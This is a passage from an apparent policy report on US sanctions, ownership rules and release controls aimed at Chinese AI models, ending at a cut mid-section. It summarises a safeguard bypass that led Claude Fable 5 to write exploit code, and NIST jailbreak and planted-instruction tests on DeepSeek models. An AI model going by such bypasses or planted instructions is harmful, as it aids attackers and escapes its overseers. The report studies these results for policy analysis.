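Even a direct payment could be hard to match to a sanctions list. Opper, another service that connects customers to models, names the company behind Moonshot's API as Moonshot AI PTE. LTD. of Singapore. If OFAC listed only the Beijing company, the 50 percent rule would still block a majority-owned Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary's name would not be on the list. Software that looked for similar names would catch the Singapore company, but it could also flag unrelated businesses, many of which use the ordinary English word "moonshot". DeepSeek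 would be easier to match because its API terms name its Hangzhou and Beijing companies (DeepSeek, 2025).

Companies also change their names. Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* describes a company on the Entity List, Tenco, that renamed itself in 2022 and again in 2024, choosing names with no obvious connection to the old one. BIS updated the entry both times, but a seller that searched for the new name before the update would have found nothing.

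Filtering by country works no better. OpenRouter's *Providers* page labels Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud as Singaporean, while LLM Gateway's *AI Providers in China* lists all four as headquartered in China. The four handled about 22 trillion tokens a month on OpenRouter, compared with about 12.5 trillion for the providers labelled Chinese. A filter that blocked only providers labelled Chinese would therefore miss almost two-thirds of the two groups' combined traffic. But a Singapore office is not itself a sign of evasion. An executive who sells data to AI companies told Fortune (2026) that all the ones he works with, "whether they're from China, Korea or Japan", use Singapore as a hub.

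A reseller can also hide the buyer, which matters when a rule restricts who may receive an American service. In 2023 Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million over sales of software and services to sanctioned customers. OFAC found that some distributors and resellers had not given Microsoft complete or accurate information about the final customers. According to Orrick (2023), a law firm, Microsoft's screening also failed to combine information from its own databases, recheck existing customers promptly, and catch common variations of restricted names. Better software would have fixed those three faults, but it could not have supplied the customer names that resellers left out.

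### Small charges, stablecoins and foreign companies

Selling tokens leaves only a log on the seller's computers, whereas a shipment of chips has customs forms and serial numbers and can be physically inspected. Banks often look more closely at unusually large or irregular payments, but AI bills are irregular anyway because they rise and fall with use. For example, a charge could go from $50 one week to $900 the next just because a programmer was busy.

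Stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, let a customer pay without a bank or card. OpenRouter accepts one called USDC, but it still knows which provider answered the customer's request. If a customer paid a Chinese developer directly in stablecoins, no router would be involved either. The transfer would appear on a public ledger, but with account addresses rather than names.

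The company that issues the stablecoin can still block payments. *Economic Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Developments* (2026), a survey by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires licensed issuers to identify customers and be able to freeze and reject transactions. An issuer could therefore freeze a developer's account once someone links the address to the developer. Foreign issuers outside the American licensing system may be less cooperative.

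Foreign companies make it harder to tell who is breaking the law as well as who gets paid. In May 2026 the Indian company Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million over gas it bought from a Dubai trader. The trader claimed that the gas was Omani or Iraqi, but OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) states that Adani should have recognized from warning signs that it came from Iran. Upstox, an Indian investment site, reports that Adani bought 35 cargoes but that only 32 involved dollar payments through American banks, which matches the 32 apparent violations in the settlement. Adani either never paid for the other three or paid entirely in Emirati dirhams.

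Sanctions would bind American customers whatever currency they paid in. But a Singapore reseller could collect dollars from Americans and pay Moonshot in yuan, which could keep the payment to Moonshot out of American banks. OFAC would then have to show that the customers' money was going to Moonshot indirectly, and most of the evidence would be in Singapore.

### Why ownership records run out

A seller that wants to know who owns a customer usually starts with a company register, but many registers record only the first layer of owners or keep that information private. OpenSanctions, which compiles data on sanctioned people and companies, therefore marks companies further down a sanctioned owner's chain without requiring a minimum stake. Its *Down the ownership chain* (2026) explains that reliable ownership figures are rare in most of the places where they matter. Such data can show a seller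 that a connection exists, but may not show whether the stake is 20% or 60%.

Governments can also remove information after sanctions begin. Russia's company register used to be unusually open, but OpenSanctions (2025) found that much of the information on sanctioned companies had disappeared. For one holding company, the official extract still showed that two ownership records existed, but the records were unavailable.

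China's public company register has become harder to use from abroad. In 2022 and 2023, several Chinese databases that repackage the register's records restricted foreign access. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July and widened the range of data whose collection can count as spying. Since November 2024, many Chinese companies have had to report the people who ultimately own or control them, but ordinary businesses can't search those reports. Some records are still available, since WireScreen could count more than 20,000 subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025.

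Even an accurate register may list only a company's legal owner and not the person who benefits, because a nominee can hold shares on someone else's behalf. On 1 October 2025, two days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the sole owner of a company that Kharon was tracking transferred half of it to each of two associates. The timing is suspicious, but a register entry alone can't show whether the former owner still controls the company.

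A correct answer about ownership can also go out of date. Suppose Anthropic accepts a Jakarta software company in January, when Chinese companies own 30% of it. In June they buy another 25%, bringing their stake to 55%. Anthropic's policy now excludes the Jakarta company, but the company's staff, bank and internet address have not changed. Anthropic would find out only if it checked again or if the company told it.

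The United States has cut back its ownership reporting requirements. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, who owned or controlled them. Its supporters argued that this would help investigators uncover abuses of shell companies (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). In August 2026 the Treasury made permanent an exemption for all companies formed in the United States. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered in an American state still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

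A Chinese company can therefore form a subsidiary in Delaware without reporting its owners to FinCEN. FinCEN will also delete the data it already holds about Americans, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN may keep older entries about foreign owners of American companies, but nobody has to update them. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the change would not compromise national security.

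Losing the database matters less to AI companies than to investigators. It was never public, so Anthropic could not have used it to check customers. It also recorded individuals rather than parent companies, and many large businesses were exempt. It would have been most useful to an investigator who already suspected a particular shell company.

### How many people are looking?

BIS would have to enforce the new chip rule, the Entity List and any ban under the ICTS supply-chain rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more leads than they could handle. Kessler was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but the staff numbers support his claim.

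| BIS | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |

The totals come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Congress seems willing to provide most of the money. A bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The number of officers abroad has doubled from the 12 that Axios (2025) reported in June 2025. But 25 people still have to cover the whole world, and the five countries in the November chip rule include some as far apart as Thailand and Brazil.

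The office that runs the ICTS rules would get no increase. Kessler testified that it is concentrating on the ban on Chinese and Russian car technology and will consider other sectors later. If the Commerce Department banned payments to Moonshot under those rules, the work would go to this office, which expects its workload to stay steady.

### What a seller has to know

The November chip rule requires a licence for remote access only if the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. BIS can infer knowledge if a seller consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. Suppose a new Singapore company orders 1,000 H100s' worth of computing, and its emails keep mentioning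 engineers in Beijing. A seller that avoids asking about the parent company could be treated as knowing, so the standard encourages sellers to ask. But a seller that asks and receives convincing forged documents probably could not be treated as knowing.

Financial sanctions are stricter because, as Kharon notes, companies can be liable even for violations they didn't know about or intend. Under both sanctions and export law, the maximum penalty is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal $6,000 payment could therefore in theory cost the start-up about 60 times the amount paid, although OFAC usually settles for far less. Deliberate violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

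Total penalties have risen sharply but depend on a few cases. Kessler put BIS penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. OFAC penalties rose from about $49 million to more than $265 million, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. About $215 million of that came from GVA Capital, the venture firm that managed an oligarch's money. Without that case, OFAC's totals for the two years would have been almost equal. OFAC brought only 14 public cases in 2025 and had brought five in 2026 when Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) went to press.

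### What gets caught

Many published cases involve a restricted party whose identity the seller knew or could have found. Coastal PVA Technology settled with BIS for $1.7 million for selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, signed tuition agreements with parents whom OFAC had sanctioned for supporting a Mexican drug cartel. The National Law Review reports that the tuition was often paid by credit card or by unlisted third parties in Mexico. A bank checking those payments might have found nothing, but the school had the parents' names on its contracts. The school settled for $1.72 million over 89 apparent violations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

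Other cases come to light because the company reports itself. According to OFAC, the online broker TradeStation disclosed that it had served people in Iran, Syria and Crimea, and it paid $1.1 million for 481 apparent violations. Bosch, the German engineering company, disclosed shipments worth about $72 million to Huawei or its affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) dates the shipments from September 2020 to September 2024, so a company with ample legal resources made the mistake for four years.

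BIS halved its penalty for Bosch to $36 million because the company had come forward and cooperated. Holland & Knight (2026) put Bosch's pre-tax profit on the sales at about $11.4 million, so the full penalty would have been roughly six times the profit. A company that cared only about money and expected the full penalty would be deterred if it thought its chance of being caught was above about one in six. Nobody knows the real chance, because undetected violations can't be counted. Self-reported cases also come mostly from companies with compliance departments, so they are poor evidence about small resellers that never check for violations.

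None of these cases involved tokens from an AI model. TradeStation's is perhaps the closest, since it served customers through online accounts, as AI companies do, but its problem was where its customers were located rather than who owned them.

### How companies and their owners adapt

The best statistical evidence on hidden money comes from research on financial sanctions in general. *Sanction Havens* (Kavakli, Marcolongo and Zambiasi, 2025) combines banking data from the Bank for International Settlements with leaked records of offshore companies. An earlier version, *Sanction-busting through tax havens*, found that countries under sanctions held less money in the countries imposing them and more in tax havens. The 2025 version finds evidence that this shift is weaker when powerful countries back the sanctions, presumably because the havens fear those countries. This suggests that pressure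 on tax havens can work even if their company records stay closed. But banking totals can't show which companies moved the money or why.

*To Comply or Not to Comply* used trade data to study how companies in neutral countries responded to sanctions on Russia. It found that domestic firms there increased their exports of sanctioned goods. Firms that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more, while those that bought more inputs from them were more likely to reroute goods to Russia. By analogy, a Singapore reseller with mostly American customers would have a stronger reason to obey an American payment ban than one with few.

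The study also found that financial sanctions led multinationals to buy less from Russia in industries that depend on trade finance, such as bank loans and guarantees for shipments. This pressure would matter less for AI because customers rarely need a loan to buy tokens. But they do need a way to pay, which gives card companies some of the influence over AI sales that lenders have over trade in goods.

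Much of the evidence of Entity List evasion consists of individual cases, often from companies that sell ownership data. Kharon found that the chip designer Biren formed subsidiaries after BIS listed it, and that the listing did not cover them. BIS listed Inspur, a Chinese technology group, in March 2023, but Kharon found procurement records showing that an Inspur subsidiary that was not yet listed was still receiving Western chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2024, including a machine from California. These cases show that unlisted subsidiaries were a gap in the controls, but not how often companies used it. A new subsidiary may also have an ordinary business purpose.

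The Affiliates Rule would close that gap, though Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told The Wire China that companies could restructure to bring ownership below 50%. He argued that even a 1% stake can bring control in practice.

### Deterring without catching everyone

Enforcers don't have to trace every payment if the threat of penalties deters the companies that most payments pass through. Few American businesses can avoid the main card networks, and most already buy from one of the large cloud providers. The card networks and cloud providers could lose far more from a penalty than they could earn from Moonshot. If Visa, Mastercard and the three biggest cloud providers all refused to deal with Moonshot, its American sales would probably fall steeply, even if some customers found another way to buy.

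Payment restrictions would work better against direct payments and revenue-sharing agreements than against small resellers abroad. They would also work better than ownership restrictions, because a cloud company can block one named developer completely but can't refuse every Chinese-owned customer unless it knows which ones they are.

The same caution can hurt lawful customers. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS told The Wire China that the Affiliates Rule could make American exporters more risk-averse, and USCBC's complaint about paused shipments suggests it did. Investigating a customer that spends $200 a month could easily cost an AI company more than it earns from the account. The cheapest response is to refuse anyone with a Chinese-sounding name, a Singapore holding company or an owner that is hard to identify, even if the rule doesn't cover them.

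OFAC's March 2026 guidance on sham transfers adds to this pressure, because control is even harder to establish from records than an ownership percentage. Banks also face the opposite pressure. Paul, Weiss describe an August 2025 executive order against "debanking", which tells banks to judge customers individually and not to refuse lawful businesses for political reasons. A bank that closed the accounts of every company using a Chinese model, while such use was legal, might conflict with that policy.

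### Which remedies would help?

Customer identification is most useful against restricted buyers. After its sanctions problems, Microsoft made staff review the final customer, the deal's structure and any restrictions before signing Russian service contracts, according to Compliance Chief 360. That level of checking makes sense for a company renting 1,000 chips, but hardly for someone spending $20. It would also do little for a payment ban, because OpenRouter already knows its customers' accounts, and the government lacks the link to the provider. Sellers of fraudulent Claude accounts also showed that a customer can pass a check under a false name.

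Better ownership databases would spare thousands of sellers from repeating the same research and could alert them when a stake changes, if the register records it. But they can't reveal a nominee whose agreement is private. A database that marks every possible connection will also lead cautious companies to refuse more lawful customers. A government list of covered subsidiaries would give sellers more certainty than a private database, though BIS would have to find the companies itself and keep up with new ones.

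For payments, audits of routers and hosts look more promising. An auditor could compare a router's usage logs with its payments to providers and add up how much went to each Chinese developer, without reading any customer's prompts. The router already keeps these records for billing. But the auditor would see only the first company the router paid. If that company was a foreign reseller, the auditor could not trace the money further unless the reseller's contract required it to disclose its accounts.

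Whistleblower rewards can reveal what records don't show, because someone inside the company often knows. In the Microsoft case, employees in Russia used a pseudonym to get an order past the screening. BIS also found that they discussed selling through affiliates that were not on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS And OFAC Reach Sanctions Settlement With Microsoft*. A colleague could have reported either. The Justice Department added corporate sanctions offences to its whistleblower programme in 2025, and a separate Treasury programme can pay 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a tip about a case the size of IMG Academy's could earn between $172,000 and $516,000. Rewards wouldn't help when a company honestly doesn't know who its customer is, and few people would report a start-up over a $6,000 bill.

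## How do these restrictions compare with controls on releasing models?

A release control applies to the model itself, so officials can enforce it without tracing payments or ownership. Since January 2025, the American government has adopted one control on the weights of closed models, which it never enforced, and has made one company withdraw two models for 19 days. It has not stopped private companies from downloading or running Chinese open-weight models, although officials discussed restrictions in July 2026.

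### The control on closed weights

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, about 30 times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. BIS treated sending such weights abroad much like shipping controlled equipment.

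The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export covered weights to the lowest tier, which included China. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the top tier (the United States and its close allies) could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. This control on releasing models therefore included an ownership test.

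Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* points out that the rule did not cover open-weight models. An American developer that could not have sent its closed weights to a company in Shanghai could still have published them for anyone to download, including that company. This exemption is consistent with other export rules, which generally don't apply to published software. A licence requirement would also achieve little when anyone can download the file.

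Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. BIS formally removed the control on weights, the only one it had in place, on 19 November 2026, in the same document that began restricting remote access to chips, as Morrison Foerster reports.

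### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market.

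Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

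The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. If Anthropic's tests are right, people could still download an open Chinese model with the same demonstrated ability after the order removed Fable, a closed American model.

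The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without public consultation. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is unclear whether the law allows this, because export controls require an export, and a user in Paris who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights.

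Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the theory that access "releases" the model's technology to the user. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The Commerce Department could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But according to the essay, people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, which BIS's rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude. Rozenshtein finds a stronger argument for controlling particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because export rules define technology partly as information needed to develop or use controlled items. A company that had lost access sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have settled the question.

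The letter was poorly targeted as a way to keep strong AI from Chinese companies. Its definition of a foreign national covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. A British engineer in London lost access, while a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary did not count as foreign, although many of its staff might have.

Fable came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government had therefore obtained a change to the product that a payment or ownership restriction could not have produced. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile.

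The episode also affected other developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, and objects that the administration completed the framework in August without publishing it. This pressure works on American companies that keep their weights secret, but Moonshot is in Beijing, and anyone could have downloaded Kimi K3 by the time American officials had finished a 30-day review of it.

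### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable because every copy ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Moonshot could delete Kimi K3 from its own pages, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that public sites and file-sharing networks also hold copies, and that a company can run one on machines with no internet connection, where regulators can't see it.

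Users also change the weights by training the model further on their own data or compressing it to run on cheaper machines, and they use its answers to train other models. An inspector could recognise an untouched copy of Kimi K3 by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. After enough changes, it is hard to say whether the result is still a Chinese model.

A ban on hosting wouldn't remove any downloaded copies, but it could still have a large effect, because most companies don't run big models themselves. Suppose the government forbade American companies to host Kimi K3 for others. The bookkeeping start-up, which now pays a host $6,000 a month, could legally lease machines and run its own copy. The 1.56-terabyte model is slightly too big for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so the start-up would need two servers. At a guessed rental price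 of $3 an hour per chip, the 16 chips would cost about $35,000 a month. The start-up would almost certainly choose another model.

A hosting ban would do much less to limit access to small models. Some versions of Alibaba's Qwen run on a laptop, so their users don't need a host.

Banning use as well as hosting would cover the start-up's own servers. Large companies would probably obey, because auditors, customers and employees might find out if they didn't. But the government would have to decide which models the ban covered. An article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. The first case already exists, since Anysphere's Composer 2 began as a version of Kimi. A payment restriction mostly avoids this question, because enforcers need to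 know only whether Moonshot gets money.

### Does free speech protect weights?

No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but courts have ruled on other kinds of code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about government controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court allowed an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

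Weights resemble the DVD program in that people mostly want them for what they do. People don't read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to learn the company's views. But researchers do study weights and publish altered versions to share what they have found, which looks more like the exchange of ideas in *Junger*.

As a foreign company abroad, Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights of its own, but a First Amendment challenge could still be made because Americans have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. One item at issue was a copy of the *Peking Review*.

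The government's reason for a ban would probably matter a great deal in court. The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 TikTok law largely because the app collected Americans' data and its Chinese owner might have to hand that data over to the Chinese government. That reason fits Moonshot's own API well, but not a copy of Kimi K3 on an American server. Security flaws would be a more plausible reason to ban the copy. A ban based on the model's answers about Tiananmen Square would be the hardest to defend, because it would single out a political viewpoint.

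### The argument of July 2026

Reports that the administration might ban Chinese models prompted two letters within three days. On 22 July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies asked officials to keep foreign open models available, with "proportionate safeguards". The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* identifies the letter's organiser as the newly formed Little Tech Association. Suhail Doshi, a member of the association, predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the survivors paying Anthropic. A White House official told reporters that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban.

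The start-ups' main evidence was a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, quoted by the Atlantic Council, in which almost half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The survey shows that a ban on all open weights would disrupt many start-ups, but not how many depend on Chinese models in particular or how hard switching would be for them.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies published the second letter on 24 July. *Regulate, Don't Ban*, in Just Security, treats the two letters as one, but Google and OpenAI joined the second one over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX.

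Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) never mentions China. It argues that open weights let companies use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. The signatories ask the government to address unlawful copying of closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" rather than restrict distillation in general.

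Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, DigitalOcean hosts Kimi K3, and DoorDash uses Kimi. OpenAI and Google have less obvious reasons to sign, because they mostly sell closed models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions whether the largest developers are sincere. When reporters pressed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban.

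Sacks had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain customers from a ban, so they have a motive, but the evidence that they asked for one is weak. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not say which laboratories or allies. OpenAI then signed the letter against restrictions, though it gave up little by signing.

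Anthropic did not sign. In a post on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that a ban would address neither of his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. It could train that model in secret, so it would not matter whether American businesses used Chinese models. The other is that someone will use a capable model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Published weights may increase that risk, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

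Amodei proposed three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus from materials that are easy to buy, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

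*Regulate, Don't Ban* interprets the proposal on distillation as an indirect ban, because officials could use unproven accusations to exclude Chinese models while leaving American open models alone. The post, however, says that a blanket ban is the wrong remedy for distillation, though it does not specify the right one. A fine for using false accounts would leave Kimi K3 on the market. A full sanctions designation would remove the model from the largest platforms, which could give Anthropic much of the commercial benefit of a ban it had not asked for.

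The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government punish wrongful conduct without restricting code. Prosecutors could pursue account fraud and trade secret theft, export officials could restrict chips, and agencies could decline to buy Chinese models, but private companies would keep the right to run published weights. Its author, JP Schnapper-Casteras, is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. His approach avoids the difficulty of defining a Chinese model, but it offers little protection against an overseas attacker who uses one, since American prosecutors may never reach him.

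### Testing as the price of market access

Both Just Security articles propose that the government test Chinese models, but they differ on what should count as failing. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes testing for dangerous abilities, including the ability to escape human control, and letting the tester withdraw a model's approval if it later finds a flaw. The article responds to the objection that China would refuse by noting that Beijing already screens AI models before companies offer them to the public there, although it screens them for political content.

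*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also in Just Security, is by a former State Department official. It proposes starting with published test results and voluntary standards. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt the standards first, and federal purchasing rules would follow. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to justify supply-chain restrictions on particular models, developers or uses. The tests would cover backdoors and resistance to manipulation, but also "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The official expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing.

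Kimi K3 could therefore pass the safety tests in one proposal but fail those in the other because it repeats Beijing's account of history. A political test does little harm as voluntary advice to buyers, but requiring a model to pass it before it can be sold would raise a First Amendment problem because the test singles out a viewpoint.

Existing test results give some support to concerns about security. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) summarises tests of DeepSeek models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions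 that an attacker had planted.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This could be true even though DeepSeek's safeguards are poor, because the cause may be how DeepSeek trained its models rather than its decision to publish them. But even good safeguards on an open model offer limited protection, since a user with the weights can remove the safeguards with further training. A tester therefore has to remove Kimi K3's safeguards to find out what an attacker could do with it.

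Open weights make testing easier because a government can run them without the developer's permission, as the American and British governments could have done when they assessed Kimi K3 soon after its release. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, can publish in Beijing without waiting for an American result, so a failed test would come too late to prevent release. Requiring Chinese open-weight models to pass a test for market access would in effect ban the hosting, and perhaps the business use, of models that haven't passed.

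### The controls side by side

The table separates release controls on closed models from bans on published weights, because the developer can switch off only the closed model.

| | Payment restriction | Ownership restriction | Withdrawal of a closed model | Ban on hosting or using published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it stops** | American money reaching a Chinese developer | Sales of AI services or computing to Chinese-owned customers | All use of the model, or use by the people the order covers | Open hosting and business use in the United States |
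| **What it leaves available** | Free apps, and weights that hosts may use without paying | Other sellers' models, and open weights | Other models, including open ones | Downloaded copies, and hosts abroad |
| **Who must comply** | Customers, hosts, routers and banks | AI companies, chip exporters and data centres | The developer and its cloud partners | Hosts, download sites and perhaps every user |
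| **How fast it acts** | At once on direct payments | At once on known customers, slowly on hidden ones | Within hours | Within days on large hosts, perhaps never on private copies |
| **Can it be reversed?** | Yes | Yes, as with the Affiliates Rule | Yes, as with Fable 5 | Yes in law, but customers may have moved on |
| **How people evade it** | Resellers abroad | False accounts, or stakes below the threshold | Similar models, or stolen weights | Private copies, altered versions and foreign hosts |

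The speeds are for rules already in force. Drafting a rule can take much longer, and the "is informed" letter was fast partly because it involved one company and no public consultation. The government could not control Chinese open-weight models in the same way, because it could write to every large American host but not to everyone who had downloaded the weights.

Ownership restrictions govern what Chinese companies may buy, so they have no effect on a Chinese model that is already published. They might affect later models, because a laboratory that can't rent advanced chips or collect Claude's answers may train a weaker model, whether or not it publishes the weights.

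### Are payment controls the only ones that work against open weights?

Payment restrictions have some advantages over release controls. Once Moonshot has published a model, the US government can no longer prevent its release, but it can still stop Americans from paying for it. A payment ban also doesn't require anyone to find private copies or to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese.

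A payment ban limits the developer's income but doesn't restrict the weights, so American hosts could keep selling access to a model with a permissive licence. The ban would affect Kimi K3 more only because of Moonshot's licence, which the company could change.

A hosting ban would remove either model from every law-abiding American platform, whatever the model's licence allowed. The start-up's choice between $6,000 and $35,000 a month suggests that most small companies would then stop using very large models. Chip controls can also make future open-weight models harder to train. So the claim is false as it stands. Payment controls are better described as the least intrusive way to reduce a developer's American income after it has published its weights.

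### Do payment controls miss the safety risk?

Restrictions on payments and ownership do little to prevent deliberate misuse of models that have already been released. A criminal who wants Kimi K3's help with a cyberattack can use a free copy or a foreign host, even if Moonshot loses its American revenue. The restrictions also don't remove hidden flaws in the weights.

Data is the main exception, because a payment ban pushes businesses off Moonshot's own API, which removes a security risk even though the model stays available. If a ban made the largest hosts drop Kimi K3, fewer ordinary businesses would also be exposed to any flaws in it.

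The criticism applies almost as strongly to a ban on hosting or using a model. Amodei's point about attackers holds here too, because someone planning a crime will not obey such a ban. Only a control applied before publication could keep dangerous weights from attackers altogether, and the United States cannot impose one on a developer in Beijing. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks that may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

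Until then, the best place to limit misuse of a very large open model is probably the host. Few criminals can afford 16 advanced chips, so many would have to run the model on a host's computers, and the host could watch for attacks and close accounts. A government could require such monitoring without banning the model or restricting payments to Moonshot. Monitoring would not stop a foreign intelligence service, which can buy its own machines, and it would become less useful as smaller models gained the same abilities.

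## What do the restrictions cost, and how has China responded?

So far the restrictions have harmed American users little, because no federal rule stops a private company from paying for a Chinese model or running one. They have hurt American sellers more. China's strongest response was to restrict exports of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It then agreed to pause those export restrictions in exchange for a pause in the Affiliates Rule.

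### Lindy.ai's switch to DeepSeek

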